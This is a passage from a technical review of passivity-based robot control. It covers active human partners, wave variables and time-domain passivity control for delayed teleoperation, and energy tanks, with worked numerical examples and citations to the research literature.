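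Living tissue can be active without reacting to the robot. A beating heart pushes on a surgical instrument with muscle power, but mostly at its own rhythm, so a designer can treat it as a surface that moves within a known range. An animal in a milking stall, however, reacts to touch and cannot be told to relax, so measurements on cooperative volunteers are a poor guide to how it will behave.

Califano and colleagues question whether it matters much, when designing a robot for a complex task, if the environment is passive or active. These examples give that doubt some support, because a steady push from a motor can be harmless. The stability of the pair depends on how the partner's force changes with the robot's motion.

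### What a passive robot still guarantees

A passive robot limits the energy it contributes even when its partner is active. The passivity inequality holds for every force pattern, so a robot that starts with 0.5 J of stored energy can add at most 0.5 J to the exchange, whether it touches a sponge or a person shakes it.

This bound still allows the robot to return energy that the partner supplied. A person who compresses a 500 N/m virtual spring by 10 cm stores 2.5 J in it, and the robot may return that energy when they let go. A robot with two contacts can also transmit energy from one to the other. If a motorised door pushes the robot's elbow while the robot's hand rests on a patient, the patient may receive energy from the door as well as the energy initially stored in the robot.

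If a person does not behave passively, there is no guarantee that the person and robot will settle together. A 3 kg arm on a 500 N/m spring has a natural frequency of about 2 Hz, and a person can push in time with it. If the arm has only 5 N·s/m of damping, a sinusoidal push at that frequency with an amplitude of 5 N produces a peak speed of 1 m/s. With 77 N·s/m, enough to prevent overshoot, the peak is about 0.06 m/s. Both motions remain bounded because the push has a fixed amplitude. If the person pushes harder as the motion grows, the oscillation can grow until it reaches the limit of their strength or of the motors.

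### Stability with a bounded model of the person

If the designer can bound how active a person is, the stability analysis need not assume passivity. Jazayeri and colleagues do this for teleoperation, in which a person moves one robot by hand and a second robot copies the motion elsewhere. They assume that the remote environment is passive and that the real part of the person's impedance never falls below −a, where a is the shortage. Let R₁₁ and R₂₂ be the real parts of the system's impedance at the environment's and the person's port, and Z₁₂ and Z₂₁ the terms that couple the ports. Besides requiring that the system have no unstable poles, they derive

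R₁₁ ≥ 0, R₂₂ ≥ a, and 2R₁₁(R₂₂ − a) ≥ Re(Z₁₂Z₂₁) + |Z₁₂Z₂₁|

at every frequency. With a = 0, this is Llewellyn's criterion, the standard test for passive partners. The person's shortage simply subtracts from the damping at their port. Jazayeri and colleagues also put upper limits on the person's impedance in their model, but those limits have no effect on the result.

If a system has R₁₁ and R₂₂ both equal to 20 N·s/m and two equal, real coupling terms, a passive user permits coupling of up to 20 N·s/m. Dyck's most active position-holding participant, with a passivity shortage of 15.4 N·s/m, lowers this limit to 9.6 N·s/m. A relaxed user with an excess of 4.3 N·s/m, counted as a negative shortage, raises it from 20 to only 22 N·s/m. For this system, designing for an active user loses far more performance than a relaxed user's excess can recover.

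*Stability of sampled-data, delayed haptic interaction under passive or active operator* (Miandashti and Tavakoli, 2014) also allows active operators, in systems where a computer samples the motion and several users may share a virtual environment. These methods need a reliable bound on the person's behaviour, and the condition of Jazayeri and colleagues also treats the person as a linear impedance. The linear assumption is a weak point. Dyck's linear models fitted relaxed arms well, but those arms were already passive. When participants held their position against sudden pushes, the models explained at most half of the variation in force.

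## Passivity under communication delay: wave variables and time-domain passivity control

A delayed link between a passive person and a passive object can make the combined system unstable, because the link itself can add energy. The standard case is teleoperation with force feedback, in which the link sends the velocity of the operator's handle to a remote arm and returns the contact force. Slotine and Niemeyer's patent *Telerobotic system* describes what happens when the delay exceeds a human reaction time of about 0.1 s. The operator keeps pushing because the handle does not resist yet, although the remote arm is already pressing hard on the object. The force then arrives and throws the handle back, the remote arm copies that movement after another delay, and the oscillation grows.

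### How a delayed link creates energy

Let v_m be the velocity of the handle and F_m the force with which it resists the operator. Let v_s be the velocity of the remote arm and F_s the force it exerts on the object. Power enters the link at the handle as F_m·v_m and leaves at the remote end as F_s·v_s. With a delay of T in each direction,

v_s(t) = v_m(t − T) and F_m(t) = F_s(t − T)

Suppose the remote arm stirs a thick liquid that acts as a damper, so F_s = B·v_s. The operator then feels B·v_m(t − 2T), the damper's force one round trip late. If the handle moves back and forth with velocity V cos ωt, the operator supplies an average power of ½BV² cos(2ωT), while the liquid absorbs ½BV². The link creates the difference:

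½BV² (1 − cos 2ωT)

With B = 20 N·s/m, V = 0.2 m/s and one cycle per second, the liquid absorbs 0.4 W. At a delay of 50 ms, the operator supplies 0.32 W of that. At 250 ms, the force arrives exactly reversed, so the handle drives the operator's hand with 0.4 W while the liquid absorbs another 0.4 W. The motors at the two ends supply all 0.8 W.

### Wave variables

Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, removed this source of energy by changing what the two ends send each other. They tried their control law on a hand controller with a single axis. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, introduced the same idea in the form of wave variables, which mix force and velocity:

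u = (b·v + F)/√(2b), w = (b·v − F)/√(2b)

The wave u travels from the handle to the remote arm, and w travels back. The designer chooses the positive constant b, the wave impedance, which has the units of damping. Subtracting the squares gives u² − w² = 4bvF/(2b) = 2Fv, so

F·v = ½(u² − w²)

The term ½u² is the power travelling towards the remote arm, and ½w² is the power coming back. Each end computes its command from the wave it receives and its own measurement. The remote arm moves at v_s = (√(2b)·u − F_s)/b, and the handle resists with F_m = b·v_m − √(2b)·w.

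If the delay is constant, each wave arrives with the energy it had when it left. Subtracting the energy that has left the link from the energy that has entered it, with the link empty at the start, leaves only the waves still in transit:

E(t) = ½ ∫ (u_m² + w_s²) ds, taken from t − T to t

Here u_m is the wave leaving the handle and w_s the wave leaving the remote arm. This energy cannot be negative, so the link stores energy but never creates any. The result holds for any constant delay, even if its length is unknown.

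In the liquid example, setting b to 20 N·s/m makes F_s equal to b·v_s, so no wave returns. The operator immediately feels a damper of 20 N·s/m and supplies 0.4 W, which the liquid absorbs 250 ms later.

### Reflections and the choice of b

No wave returned because b happened to equal the damping of the liquid. In general, a remote damper B returns a wave whose amplitude is (b − B)/(b + B) times that of the incoming wave. For b = 20 N·s/m, a damper of 60 N·s/m returns half the amplitude with its sign reversed, and so a quarter of the power. A rigid wall returns all the power. If the handle does not match b either, the returning wave reflects again there and echoes keep arriving.

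Slotine and Niemeyer point out that the operator cannot tell such an echo from a wave caused by contact. They therefore add damping at both ends so that each end's impedance matches b while the arm moves freely. A wave then returns only when the arm touches something.

Matching makes the handle harder to move. With b = 20 N·s/m, moving it at 0.2 m/s takes 4 N even when the remote arm is in free air. A lower b reduces this drag but weakens the force feedback. Slotine and Niemeyer suggest letting the operator adjust b to the task. *Transparency and Tuning of Wave-Based Bilateral Teleoperation Systems* also reports that b strongly affects transparency, which is how accurately the operator feels what the remote arm touches.

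With wave variables, delay makes a rigid wall at the remote end feel like a spring of stiffness b/T during slow movements, where b is the wave impedance and T is the delay. For b = 20 N·s/m, the stiffness is 400 N/m at a delay of 50 ms and 80 N/m at 250 ms.

The same softness reduces the force of the remote arm's first contact. Suppose the handle moves at v = 0.2 m/s when the arm meets a wall, with a delay of 250 ms each way. If the link sends plain position commands, the set-point travels another 10 cm before the operator's reaction can arrive, and a 500 N/m impedance controller presses with 50 N. With matched waves and b = 20 N·s/m, the growing contact force slows the set-point and stops it when the force reaches 2bv, or 8 N. An operator who pushes harder can still raise the force, so wave variables do not limit sustained force.

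### Position drift and varying delay

The basic scheme turns waves into velocity commands, so nothing corrects an error in position. If the network loses 50 ms of data while the handle moves at 0.2 m/s, and the remote arm stops during the gap, it stays 1 cm behind. Chopra, Spong and colleagues note in *On Position Tracking in Bilateral Teleoperation* that passivity-based schemes guarantee that velocities match but generally not positions, and that both contact and an initial offset can cause drift. Bakhshi and Talebi (2017) describe one repair in *Stability and Transparency Analysis of a Bilateral Teleoperation*, which is to send each wave together with its integral, because the integral contains the position.

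A varying delay is more serious because it can make the link create energy again. If the delay grows by 0.2 s every second, a wave that took 1 s to send takes 1.25 s to arrive. If it carried 1 W, the sender put in 1 J and the receiver gets out 1.25 J. Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, prove that a growing delay creates energy in this way and a shrinking delay does not. They restore passivity by multiplying each received wave by a gain f that satisfies

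f² ≤ 1 − dT/dt

In this example, f can be at most 0.89. In a one-axis simulation with a steadily growing delay, the system without the gain was unstable even when the remote arm touched nothing, and the forces diverged against a rigid wall. With the gain, the velocities and forces stayed bounded.

The designer must know how fast the delay can grow, and Lozano and colleagues concede that a constant gain set for the worst case is too conservative the rest of the time. In the limiting case of a complete outage, if the receiver keeps repeating the last wave, the delay effectively grows by one second per second and the formula requires a gain of zero.

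### Time-domain passivity control

Wave variables alter the signals all the time, whether or not the link would otherwise have created energy. Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, instead measure the energy while the system runs and intervene only when the measurement shows a violation. Their method has two parts. The passivity observer keeps a running sum of the energy that has entered the system,

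E(n) = Σ F(k)·v(k)·Δt

where Δt is the time between samples. As long as E is zero or positive, the system has given out no more than it received. When E turns negative, the passivity controller adds a damping force αv, with

α = −E(n)/(Δt·v(n)²)

This damping removes exactly the missing energy within one sample, and the next sum includes it.

The table shows a hand pushing a light handle into a virtual wall and rebounding. The sampling interval is 1 ms, and positive velocity points into the wall.

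| Sample | Velocity (m/s) | Wall force (N) | Energy in (mJ) | Sum E (mJ) | Damping α (N·s/m) | Force applied (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 12 | −0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 10 | −1.00 | −0.72 | 72 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 40 | 0 |

At sample 4, the wall would return more energy than the hand put in, so the controller cuts the force from 10 N to 2.8 N, which brings the energy sum back to zero. At sample 5, the wall has no energy left to return, so the controller sets the wall's force to zero.

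In *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) tried the method on a haptic display running at 1,000 Hz. The operator approached a virtual block with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m at about 0.2 m/s. Without the controller, the handle bounced off the block repeatedly, and the observer's sum became more negative with each contact. With the controller, the contact settled after about 13 bounces.

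They also tested a teleoperated arm against a steel wall, without communication delay. Without the controller, contact was stable at 23 mm/s but unstable at 120 mm/s. With the controller, contact at 120 mm/s settled in about seven bounces.

The method can also compensate for slow computation. In an experiment in Hannaford and Ryu's patent, *Time domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, the computer updated a virtual object with a stiffness of 30,000 N/m at only 67 Hz. Colgate and Schenkel's sampling condition would require about 224 N·s/m of physical damping for a spring of that stiffness at that rate. The passivity controller stabilized the contact, which was highly unstable without it.

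### Late, abrupt and noisy corrections

The observer can miss a present violation because its sum still includes energy that the system absorbed earlier. If a user rubs a virtual surface for a minute and the surface dissipates 2 J, the system can then generate 2 J before the sum turns negative, enough to bring a 3 kg arm to about 1.15 m/s. In the test with the stiff block, the first bounces absorbed energy, so the controller did not act until after the eighth bounce.

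Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the sum to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 10 ms, which they took as a sign of free motion. The controller then acted about 200 ms sooner, and the contact settled after about 8 bounces instead of 13. Some other settings made the handle feel sluggish in free air or never triggered a reset. The rule suits a hand that taps an object, but a robot that wipes a table without lifting the sponge would never trigger a reset.

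In *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, Ware, Ye and colleagues monitor the power leaving a port at each moment instead of summing energy over time. This method needs no reset and is less affected by missing data. However, instantaneous power is a cruder signal, because even a passive spring outputs power when it extends after being compressed.

Corrections are abrupt because the controller tries to remove the whole deficit in one sample. The correcting force is −E/(Δt·v), so it can be very large at low speed. The 0.72 mJ deficit in the table requires 7.2 N at 0.1 m/s but 72 N at 0.01 m/s. Velocity is also hardest to measure at low speed. The haptic display measured position in steps of 0.008 mm, and one step per millisecond is 8 mm/s, so at lower speeds an estimate from successive readings jumps between zero and 8 mm/s. When the teleoperated arm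 slid slowly along a steel surface, the controller kept the arm stable, but the controller's output looked like noise.

In their patent, Hannaford and Ryu treat speeds below a small threshold as zero. In another of the patent's experiments, they limited the correcting force to 20 N, and the contact still became stable. Such a limit leaves part of the energy deficit to be corrected in later samples, so the system is briefly non-passive.

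### Energy accounts at both ends of a delayed link

Without delay, one observer can add up the energy at the handle and the remote arm. Ryu, Kwon and Hannaford (2004) used this to extend the method to two ports in *Stable teleoperation with time-domain passivity control*, with damping at whichever port the excess energy leaves. Artigas, Vilanova and colleagues show in *Time Domain Passivity Control-based Telepresence with Time Delay* that this version is no longer valid over a delayed link, where neither end has current information about the other.

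*Bilateral Controller for Time-varying Communication Delay* (유, 2007) solves this problem by counting incoming and outgoing energy separately at each end. The handle sends the total energy that has entered there, and the remote arm may give out no more than the latest total it has received. The same rule applies in the other direction. These totals never fall, so an old total can never exceed the current one, and the rule remains safe when the delay varies or messages go missing. If the operator has put in 1.5 J but the latest message reports 1.2 J, the remote arm can release only 1.2 J in total until the next message arrives.

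The operator still notices the corrections. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with existing ones, states that time-domain passivity control causes either position drift or force jitter. Drift occurs when the controller reduces a velocity command, because the arm never makes up the lost distance. *Achieving Position Synchronization in Passive Bilateral Teleoperation* (2019) describes a way to restore the lost motion using only spare energy in the account, but notes that all experiments with an extended version used constant delays.

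The choice between the two methods depends largely on how well the designer knows the network and how much the operator needs to feel.

| | Wave variables | Time-domain passivity control |
|---|---|---|
| Must be known | That the delay is constant, or how fast it can grow | No model of the delay or the object, but suitable thresholds for noise and resets |
| Measured | Velocity at the handle, force at the remote arm | Force and velocity at both ends, at every sample |
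| Felt by the operator | Constant drag, and hard objects that seem soft | Mostly unaltered contact, with sudden force pulses or vibration during corrections |

### Recent experiments and remote policies

Several recent studies of teleoperated contact did not test communication delay. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026), on opening the doors of furniture that could tip over, includes a passivity controller that runs every millisecond and a proof meant to cover delayed links. The experiments used a local link at 250 Hz, so they did not test that proof. Fu, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Active Compliant and Passive Shared Control Framework for Robotic Contact-Rich Tasks*, also did not test delay. Their robot held a set contact force with a median error of at most 0.25 N, and 12 users reported a workload 54.6% lower than with two other control modes.

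Even without delay, force feedback can inject energy. In *Sensorless Four-Channel Control Architecture Using Inverse Dynamics Modeling for Human-Scale Bilateral Teleoperation* (2026), one computer controlled both robots, yet returning the full contact force to the operator made the system unstable, while returning half kept it passive. Compensating for dry friction also injected energy, so the final controller compensated only for viscous friction.

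*Teleoperated Haircutting with Delay Compensation and Passivity-Based Control for Unilateral Internet Teleoperation* (2026) uses delays measured on the internet. It compares a conventional position-and-velocity controller with a passivity-based one under identical delays, which separates the effect of the controller from that of the network. Commands travel only one way, so the study does not test delayed force feedback.

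A learned policy on a distant server closes a delayed feedback loop if it reacts to force or displacement. When it pushes back against a displacement, the delay reduces damping, as it does with any spring force. Wave variables would make the link passive, but the stability proof also requires a passive policy, which ordinary training does not produce. A passivity observer at the robot works without a passive policy because it measures the energy that the policy's commands supply. The policy still needs an energy allowance to do useful work. Energy tanks, a later form of this accounting, make that allowance explicit.

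## Energy tanks

An energy tank is a variable in a robot's controller that records how much energy the controller may still use. Califano and colleagues credit the first one to a 2006 paper by Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi on position drift in teleoperation. A tank starts with a positive energy balance and leaves commands unchanged until that balance is nearly gone, whereas a time-domain passivity controller adds damping once its energy sum has turned negative.

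*Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) names two situations besides varying stiffness in which a robot can gain energy. Contacts can switch during manipulation, or an obstacle can hold the robot back while its controller keeps driving it toward the planned path. A tank allows the robot to gain energy in all three cases, but only up to a fixed amount.

### An account that any command can draw on

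The tank has a single state z and holds the energy T = ½z², where T now stands for energy rather than for a time. Its input u changes the state, ż = u, and its output is y = z. Let w be the joint torques that the task calls for, from whatever controller or policy computes them. The tank and the robot are linked by two equations:

τ_c = (w/z)·y and u = −(w/z)ᵀq̇

Because y equals z, the first equation gives τ_c = w, so the motors apply exactly the desired command. The second gives

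Ṫ = z·ż = −wᵀq̇

Any power the motors put into the robot leaves the tank, and any power they absorb while braking enters it. This connection is power-preserving, meaning it moves energy between the tank and the robot without creating or losing any.

The passivity proof follows from the power balance of the arm, Ė = q̇ᵀτ_c + ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀDq̇. With τ_c = w, adding the tank's energy cancels the motor term:

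Ė + Ṫ = ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀDq̇ ≤ ẋᵀF

The robot and tank together are therefore passive at the contact. This holds for any w, so a designer can prove passivity without making the controller imitate a spring and damper.

Califano and colleagues illustrate the tank with a 1 kg mass, initially at rest, that a controller pushes with a constant force of 1 N. The tank starts with 1 J. After t seconds, the mass moves at t metres per second and has ½t² joules of kinetic energy, which leaves 1 − ½t² joules in the tank. The tank is empty after √2 s (about 1.41 s), when the mass has travelled 1 m and has the full 1 J. If the controller then cuts the force, the mass stops accelerating but continues at 1.41 m/s until something stops it.

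The connection breaks down at the same moment, because w/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. The controller therefore applies αw instead of w. The factor α is zero when T has fallen below a small threshold ε and the command would not return energy to the tank; otherwise it is one. The motors can still brake the mass, since braking returns energy to the tank. Zanella and colleagues use a simpler rule that sets the whole command to zero at the threshold, so the motors can no longer brake.

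An earlier proposal defined the tank's energy as T = e^z, which is positive for every finite z, to avoid the check. Califano and colleagues show that this does not help. In the same example, z falls to minus infinity after the same 1.41 s, because the energy drawn depends on the force and the motion, not on the formula for T.

On a computer, the tank becomes a running subtraction. Over sampling period k, the motors draw

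Δe = w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k)

A joint that turns 0.01 rad under a torque of 5 N·m draws 0.05 J. Zanella and colleagues point out that this figure is exact for any sampling period if the torque stays constant between samples and the position sensor is at the motor. Because the energy sum uses the torque that the motor actually applied, it includes the extra energy that a slowly sampled virtual spring returns.

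An energy tank accounts only for work. A robot that presses with 100 N on a surface that does not give way has no velocity in the direction of the force, so it draws no energy from the tank however long it presses.

### Refilling the tank and capping it

Many designs also credit the tank with energy that the controller's damping removes from the motion. Benzi and Secchi (2022), in *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration*, do this for an admittance-controlled arm that a person guides by hand and whose virtual mass M changes during the task. Their tank follows

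Ṫ = φP_D − γP_M

where P_D = ẋᵀDẋ is the power that the virtual damping dissipates and P_M = ½ẋᵀṀẋ is the power needed to change the mass. The switch γ is one while the mass rises and zero while it falls, so the tank gains nothing from a falling mass. The switch φ is one until the tank reaches its upper limit.

Raising the mass from 3 to 6 kg at 0.4 m/s takes 0.24 J from the tank. If the person then guides the arm at 0.2 m/s against a damping of 20 N·s/m, the tank recovers this energy in 0.3 s. Without an upper limit, the tank would collect 48 J in a minute, enough to accelerate a 3 kg arm from rest to 5.7 m/s. A limit of 1 J reduces that speed to 0.8 m/s.

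Refilling the tank also uses up the margin that lets a passive robot tolerate active partners. *Visuo-Tactile Exploration of Unknown Rigid 3D Curvatures by Vision-Augmented Unified Force-Impedance Control* (Karacan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that wipes curved surfaces it has no model of. The system's stored energy changes at a rate of ẋᵀF − (1 − β)ẋᵀDẋ, where β is the share of the damping power that refills the tank. If β is one, the robot and tank together dissipate nothing, because the energy that damping removes from the motion remains available for later use. The designer then cannot rely on this damping to offset a partner's shortage of passivity. Once the tank reaches its upper limit, β drops to zero and the margin returns.

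Zanella and colleagues, by contrast, allow no refilling, even from braking. They subtract Δe when it is positive and ignore it when it is negative, arguing that many machines cannot recover mechanical energy. The difference matters for repetitive work. If a robot repeatedly lifts a 2 kg load by 0.5 m and lowers it, each lift takes 9.8 J. The basic tank recovers this energy as the load comes down, so, apart from losses, 9.8 J is enough for any number of lifts. Without refilling, ten lifts need 98 J.

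*Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), on a robot guide dog, describes a controller that enforces the tank's lower limit by first computing the level the tank would reach after the next step. If that level is too low, the controller blocks the changes that consume energy but still adds the dissipated energy to the tank.

### What the controller charges to the tank

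The tank of Zanella and colleagues accounts for all the work the motors do. In other designs, the ordinary impedance controller runs without drawing on the tank, and only actions that could break passivity use its energy. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi applied a tank to variable stiffness in 2013. *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (Dinc, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes their tank as blocking non-passive stiffness changes while the robot follows prescribed stiffness and position trajectories.

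Karacan and colleagues split the stiffness into a constant part and a variable part, K = K_const + K_var(t), and route only the force of the variable part through a tank of this kind. The tank fills when the arm moves away from the set-point and this part of the spring absorbs energy, and it drains when the spring pulls the arm back.

An energy tank would limit the growing swing in the earlier example, where the controller stiffened a frictionless arm's spring from 300 to 1,000 N/m at each peak. Suppose a tank with 1 J of usable energy and no refill from damping supplies the energy for the additional 700 N/m. The first return swing draws 0.315 J. The second would draw 1.05 J, but only 0.685 J remains, so the additional stiffness disappears partway through. The arm then has its original 0.135 J plus 1 J from the tank, and it swings to 8.7 cm on the 300 N/m spring. Later attempts to stiffen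 the spring have no effect because the tank has no usable energy left, so the swing stops growing.

In 2015, Schindlbeck and Haddadin used tanks in a controller that combines impedance control with direct force control, which compares the measured contact force with a target and corrects the difference. Force control draws almost no energy from the tank while the robot presses on a rigid surface, but if the surface disappears, the same force accelerates the arm. At a steady 10 N, a 2 J tank runs out after 20 cm, when a 3 kg arm is moving at about 1.15 m/s. According to Califano and colleagues, the 2015 design therefore also disconnects the tank when it detects a loss of contact.

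The choice of what to charge determines what the robot can still do once the tank is empty.

| Charged to the tank | Design | What remains when the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|
| All motor work | Zanella and colleagues | No motor torque; the arm sags unless gravity compensation stays outside the tank |
| The variable part of the stiffness | Karacan and colleagues | The constant spring and the damping |
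| Force control that adds energy | Karacan and colleagues | Impedance control |
| Increases in virtual mass | Benzi and Secchi | The same motion with extra damping, which the person feels |

A narrow tank protects only against the energy sources its designer identified. Karacan and colleagues' energy balance omits the work done by a moving set-point, although the set-point in their wiping task moves back and forth. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (Shao, Endo and colleagues, 2025) includes this work in the tank for impedance control and uses a second tank for force control.

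### Power limits and gradual cut-off

An energy budget limits how much energy the robot can use, but not how fast it can use it. *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks* (Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2018) adds valves that regulate the power flowing out of the tank, so one tank can supply several parts of a controller according to the priority of their tasks. A later version by the same group adjusts the power limits through repeated trials.

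In the table, a power limit of 0.5 W applies to the 1 kg mass and the 1 J tank. The controller pushes with its full force until the power reaches the limit, then reduces the force as the speed rises.

| Force commanded | Time to empty, no power limit | Peak power, no limit | Time to empty at 0.5 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N | 1.41 s | 1.4 W | 2.25 s |
| 10 N | 0.14 s | 14 W | 2.00 s |
| 100 N | 0.014 s | 141 W | 2.00 s |

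The final speed is 1.41 m/s in every case because the mass always receives 1 J of energy, but the limit makes it take longer to reach that speed. Two seconds is enough time for a person to react or for a monitor to stop the arm, whereas 14 ms is not. Power is also useful as a signal. Califano and colleagues cite work on a flying robot in which a spike in the power drawn from the tank indicated a possible loss of contact.

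Switching the command off abruptly at the tank's lower limit can cause rapid switching. Mühlbauer and colleagues tested a tank with limits of 0.01 J and 1 J on a physical arm. When a person deflected the virtual spring until the tank was empty, the controller switched the spring on and off at high frequency. A gradual cut-off avoids this by reducing the command before the tank is empty. The passivity proof still holds, because the controller deducts the energy used by the reduced command from the tank.

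Shao and colleagues multiply the command by

d = cos((1 − Aᵖ)·π/2)

where A runs from one at the top of a warning band to zero at the bottom. In normal operation p is 1, and halfway through the band the controller keeps 71% of its force. When a person or a moving object pushes energy into the robot, p rises to 10, and at the same level only 0.15% of the force remains.

### Budgets large enough for anything

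Much of the criticism of energy tanks comes from researchers who use them. The passivity proof holds for any initial tank energy, so a designer can make any command that needs finite energy formally passive by storing enough in the tank at the start. For example, a tank that starts with 1,000 J satisfies the passivity inequality even while a 3 kg arm accelerates to 26 m/s. Such a tank does not affect the robot until it runs out, and Zanella and colleagues describe it as reduced to a trick for proving passivity.

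The wiping robot of Karacan and colleagues shows how loose an energy budget can be. Its stiffness tank started with 24.5 J and had limits of 1 J and 32 J. Its force tank started at its upper limit of 2 J and had a lower limit of 1 J. The robot explored the surface in 20 s with a target force of 15 N and a mean error of about 2 N. Friction drained the stiffness tank somewhat, while the force tank stayed at 2 J. Karacan and colleagues take both tanks staying within their limits as an indication of safety. But the 23.5 J available in the stiffness tank could accelerate a 3 kg arm to about 4 m/s, so staying within these limits is weak evidence of what would happen if something went wrong.

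A full tank also allows sudden motion. When Mühlbauer and colleagues switched on a virtual spring whose set-point was some distance from the arm, the tank held enough energy to allow full stiffness at once, and the arm moved quickly. In another experiment, the arm met a hard obstacle while the set-point kept moving. The tank-based controller released 1.17 J more than the ports had supplied, compared with about 0.015 J for their method and 1.75 J with no protection. Their measure counts any use of stored tank energy as a violation, so part of the 1.17 J may be energy that the tank is allowed to release. They also warn that a tank could store energy supplied by a person and later release it in violent and unexpected motion.

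In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the tank did not empty soon enough to prevent sudden movements. They compared their controller with an established one that has separate tanks for force and impedance control, using a robot that wiped a table or held an ultrasound probe against a phantom and a human arm. The tanks held 1 to 2 J. With the established controller, the robot bounced repeatedly on its return after someone pushed it away from the soft phantom. When the scanned person suddenly raised their arm and the probe came off, the robot jumped, sometimes faster than its 0.3 m/s limit, which triggered a safety stop. At 10 N, the robot has to travel 20 cm to use 2 J, and these movements were much shorter. Rebounds from soft tissue could also refill the tank.

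Shao and colleagues add a second, small chamber of 0.1 J to each tank, which drains as soon as the person or surroundings supply more than a small amount of power. This switches off force control before the main chamber empties, and the small chamber refills in about 2 s. In simulation, an external force lifted the robot off a table and let it fall back, at 20 energy levels from 0.1 to 2.0 J with five trials each. Below 1.4 J, peak impact forces were lower with the new controller. Above that, the robot sometimes hit less hard with the old controller because its force tank had emptied, but that controller then failed to resume force control. They acknowledge that their method does not cap kinetic energy, so large impacts remain possible.

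An empty tank can also be a hazard. If a robot lifting a 2 kg load has only 5 J left in its tank, it loses its lifting force after about 25 cm, with the load in the air. With an empty stiffness tank, the robot may be unable to stiffen its grip on a plug that has just jammed. Dinc and colleagues list this blocking as a drawback of tanks, along with jitter from switching and the need to tune the budget and limits carefully.

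Califano and colleagues also see a circular pattern in some designs. An engineer starts with a passive controller and adds a safety protocol, such as a limit on energy or power. The protocol breaks passivity, so the engineer adds a tank to restore it. They ask why a control action that is already safe should need a tank, and leave the question open. One possible answer is that the safety protocol limits the harms its designer foresaw, while the passivity proof ensures stable contact with any passive object. That answer is weaker when the tank's energy budget is loose, because the contact can then oscillate hard before the tank runs out.

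### Estimating the need and granting energy in portions

The task energy is the least energy the tank must hold at the start for the robot to complete a task without emptying it. Zanella and colleagues credit the concept to Schindlbeck and Haddadin. The task energy depends on both the task and the tank design. For the ten lifts above, it is 9.8 J if lowering the load refills the tank and 98 J if it does not.

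Zanella and colleagues propose measuring how much energy the task needs. An engineer runs the controller many times without a cut-off, records each run's energy use, and starts the tank slightly above the highest value. An empty tank then indicates that the robot has departed from normal operation, for example because something is blocking its path. The researchers used 100 simulated runs for each estimate. If future runs resemble those 100, the next one has about a 1% chance of exceeding the highest value, so the added margin determines how often a healthy robot stops unnecessarily. A heavier tool or a stiffer hinge would increase the energy needed and cause more false alarms.

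An energy limit based on a good estimate of what the task needs is not arbitrary, but it may still exceed what a person can withstand. A robot that needs 20 J to open a heavy door can deliver 20 J to someone standing in the way. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, instead take the limit from ISO's specification on contact with people. *A Novel Safety Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* builds the tank from barrier functions.

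Power limits address the sudden release of stored energy, but they slow the task down. At 0.5 W, a robot can lift a 2 kg load at only 2.5 cm/s. A limit that suits free motion near a person may be far too low for lifting, so the designer needs different limits for different phases of the task.

A supervisor, a higher-level program that adds energy to the tank during the task, can keep the balance small. Suppose each 20 cm stroke of a wiping robot works against 5 N of friction and begins by accelerating a 3 kg arm to 0.2 m/s. Each stroke uses 1.06 J. Without refilling, the tank would need 10.6 J for ten strokes, which could bring the arm to 2.7 m/s if the controller released it all at once. If the supervisor adds only enough energy for one stroke at a time, the arm could reach only 0.84 m/s. Each refill should depend on evidence that the last stroke went normally, because refilling the tank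 whenever it runs low removes the limit on the total energy the controller can release.

Califano and colleagues acknowledge that a system is no longer strictly passive once a supervisor adds energy, because some of the energy that reaches the contact no longer comes from the initial store or the environment. They also note that complex tasks need energy protocols worked out case by case. Benzi and Secchi's null-space refill also adds energy in this way, though they do not describe it as such. A robot with more joints than its task requires can move its elbow without disturbing its hand. When the tank runs low, their controller drives such movements and credits the tank with the energy that damping removes from them, but the motors supply that energy. The proof treats the driving force as a second port, so the energy available at the hand is limited only by the initial store plus whatever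 the person and the controller have since added.

### Passivity without a tank

Some recent methods avoid stored energy. Mühlbauer and colleagues let the stiffness rise only as fast as the current damping power permits, or reduce the effective deflection of the spring by the same criterion. Because no energy accumulates, the robot cannot release a large amount of it later. The drawback is that a stationary robot has no damping power. When they commanded a jump in stiffness while the arm pressed against a hard obstacle, the stiffness began to rise only after the arm moved again, about two seconds later. For the robot to start moving without a person's help, they had to give the controller an initial 0.2 J, released at no more than 0.3 W, which is a small tank that is not refilled.

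Dinc and colleagues adjust the virtual mass along with the stiffness. At every step, an optimiser looks for the closest match to the desired values that satisfies

½ẋᵀṀẋ + ½xᵀK̇x − ẋᵀDẋ ≤ 0

where x is the deviation from the set-point and M the virtual mass. A falling mass releases energy that can cover a rise in stiffness. In experiments on a seven-joint arm with people disturbing it, the method followed the desired stiffness more closely than a tank-based controller. It requires a measurement of the external force. It also has the same blind spot at rest: with ẋ = 0, the first and last terms vanish, and the condition forbids any increase in stiffness along the deflection. A robot that stands still against a jammed plug and needs to push harder by stiffening has to draw on energy saved or granted beforehand, and that is what a tank provides.

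## Policies that choose stiffness and damping

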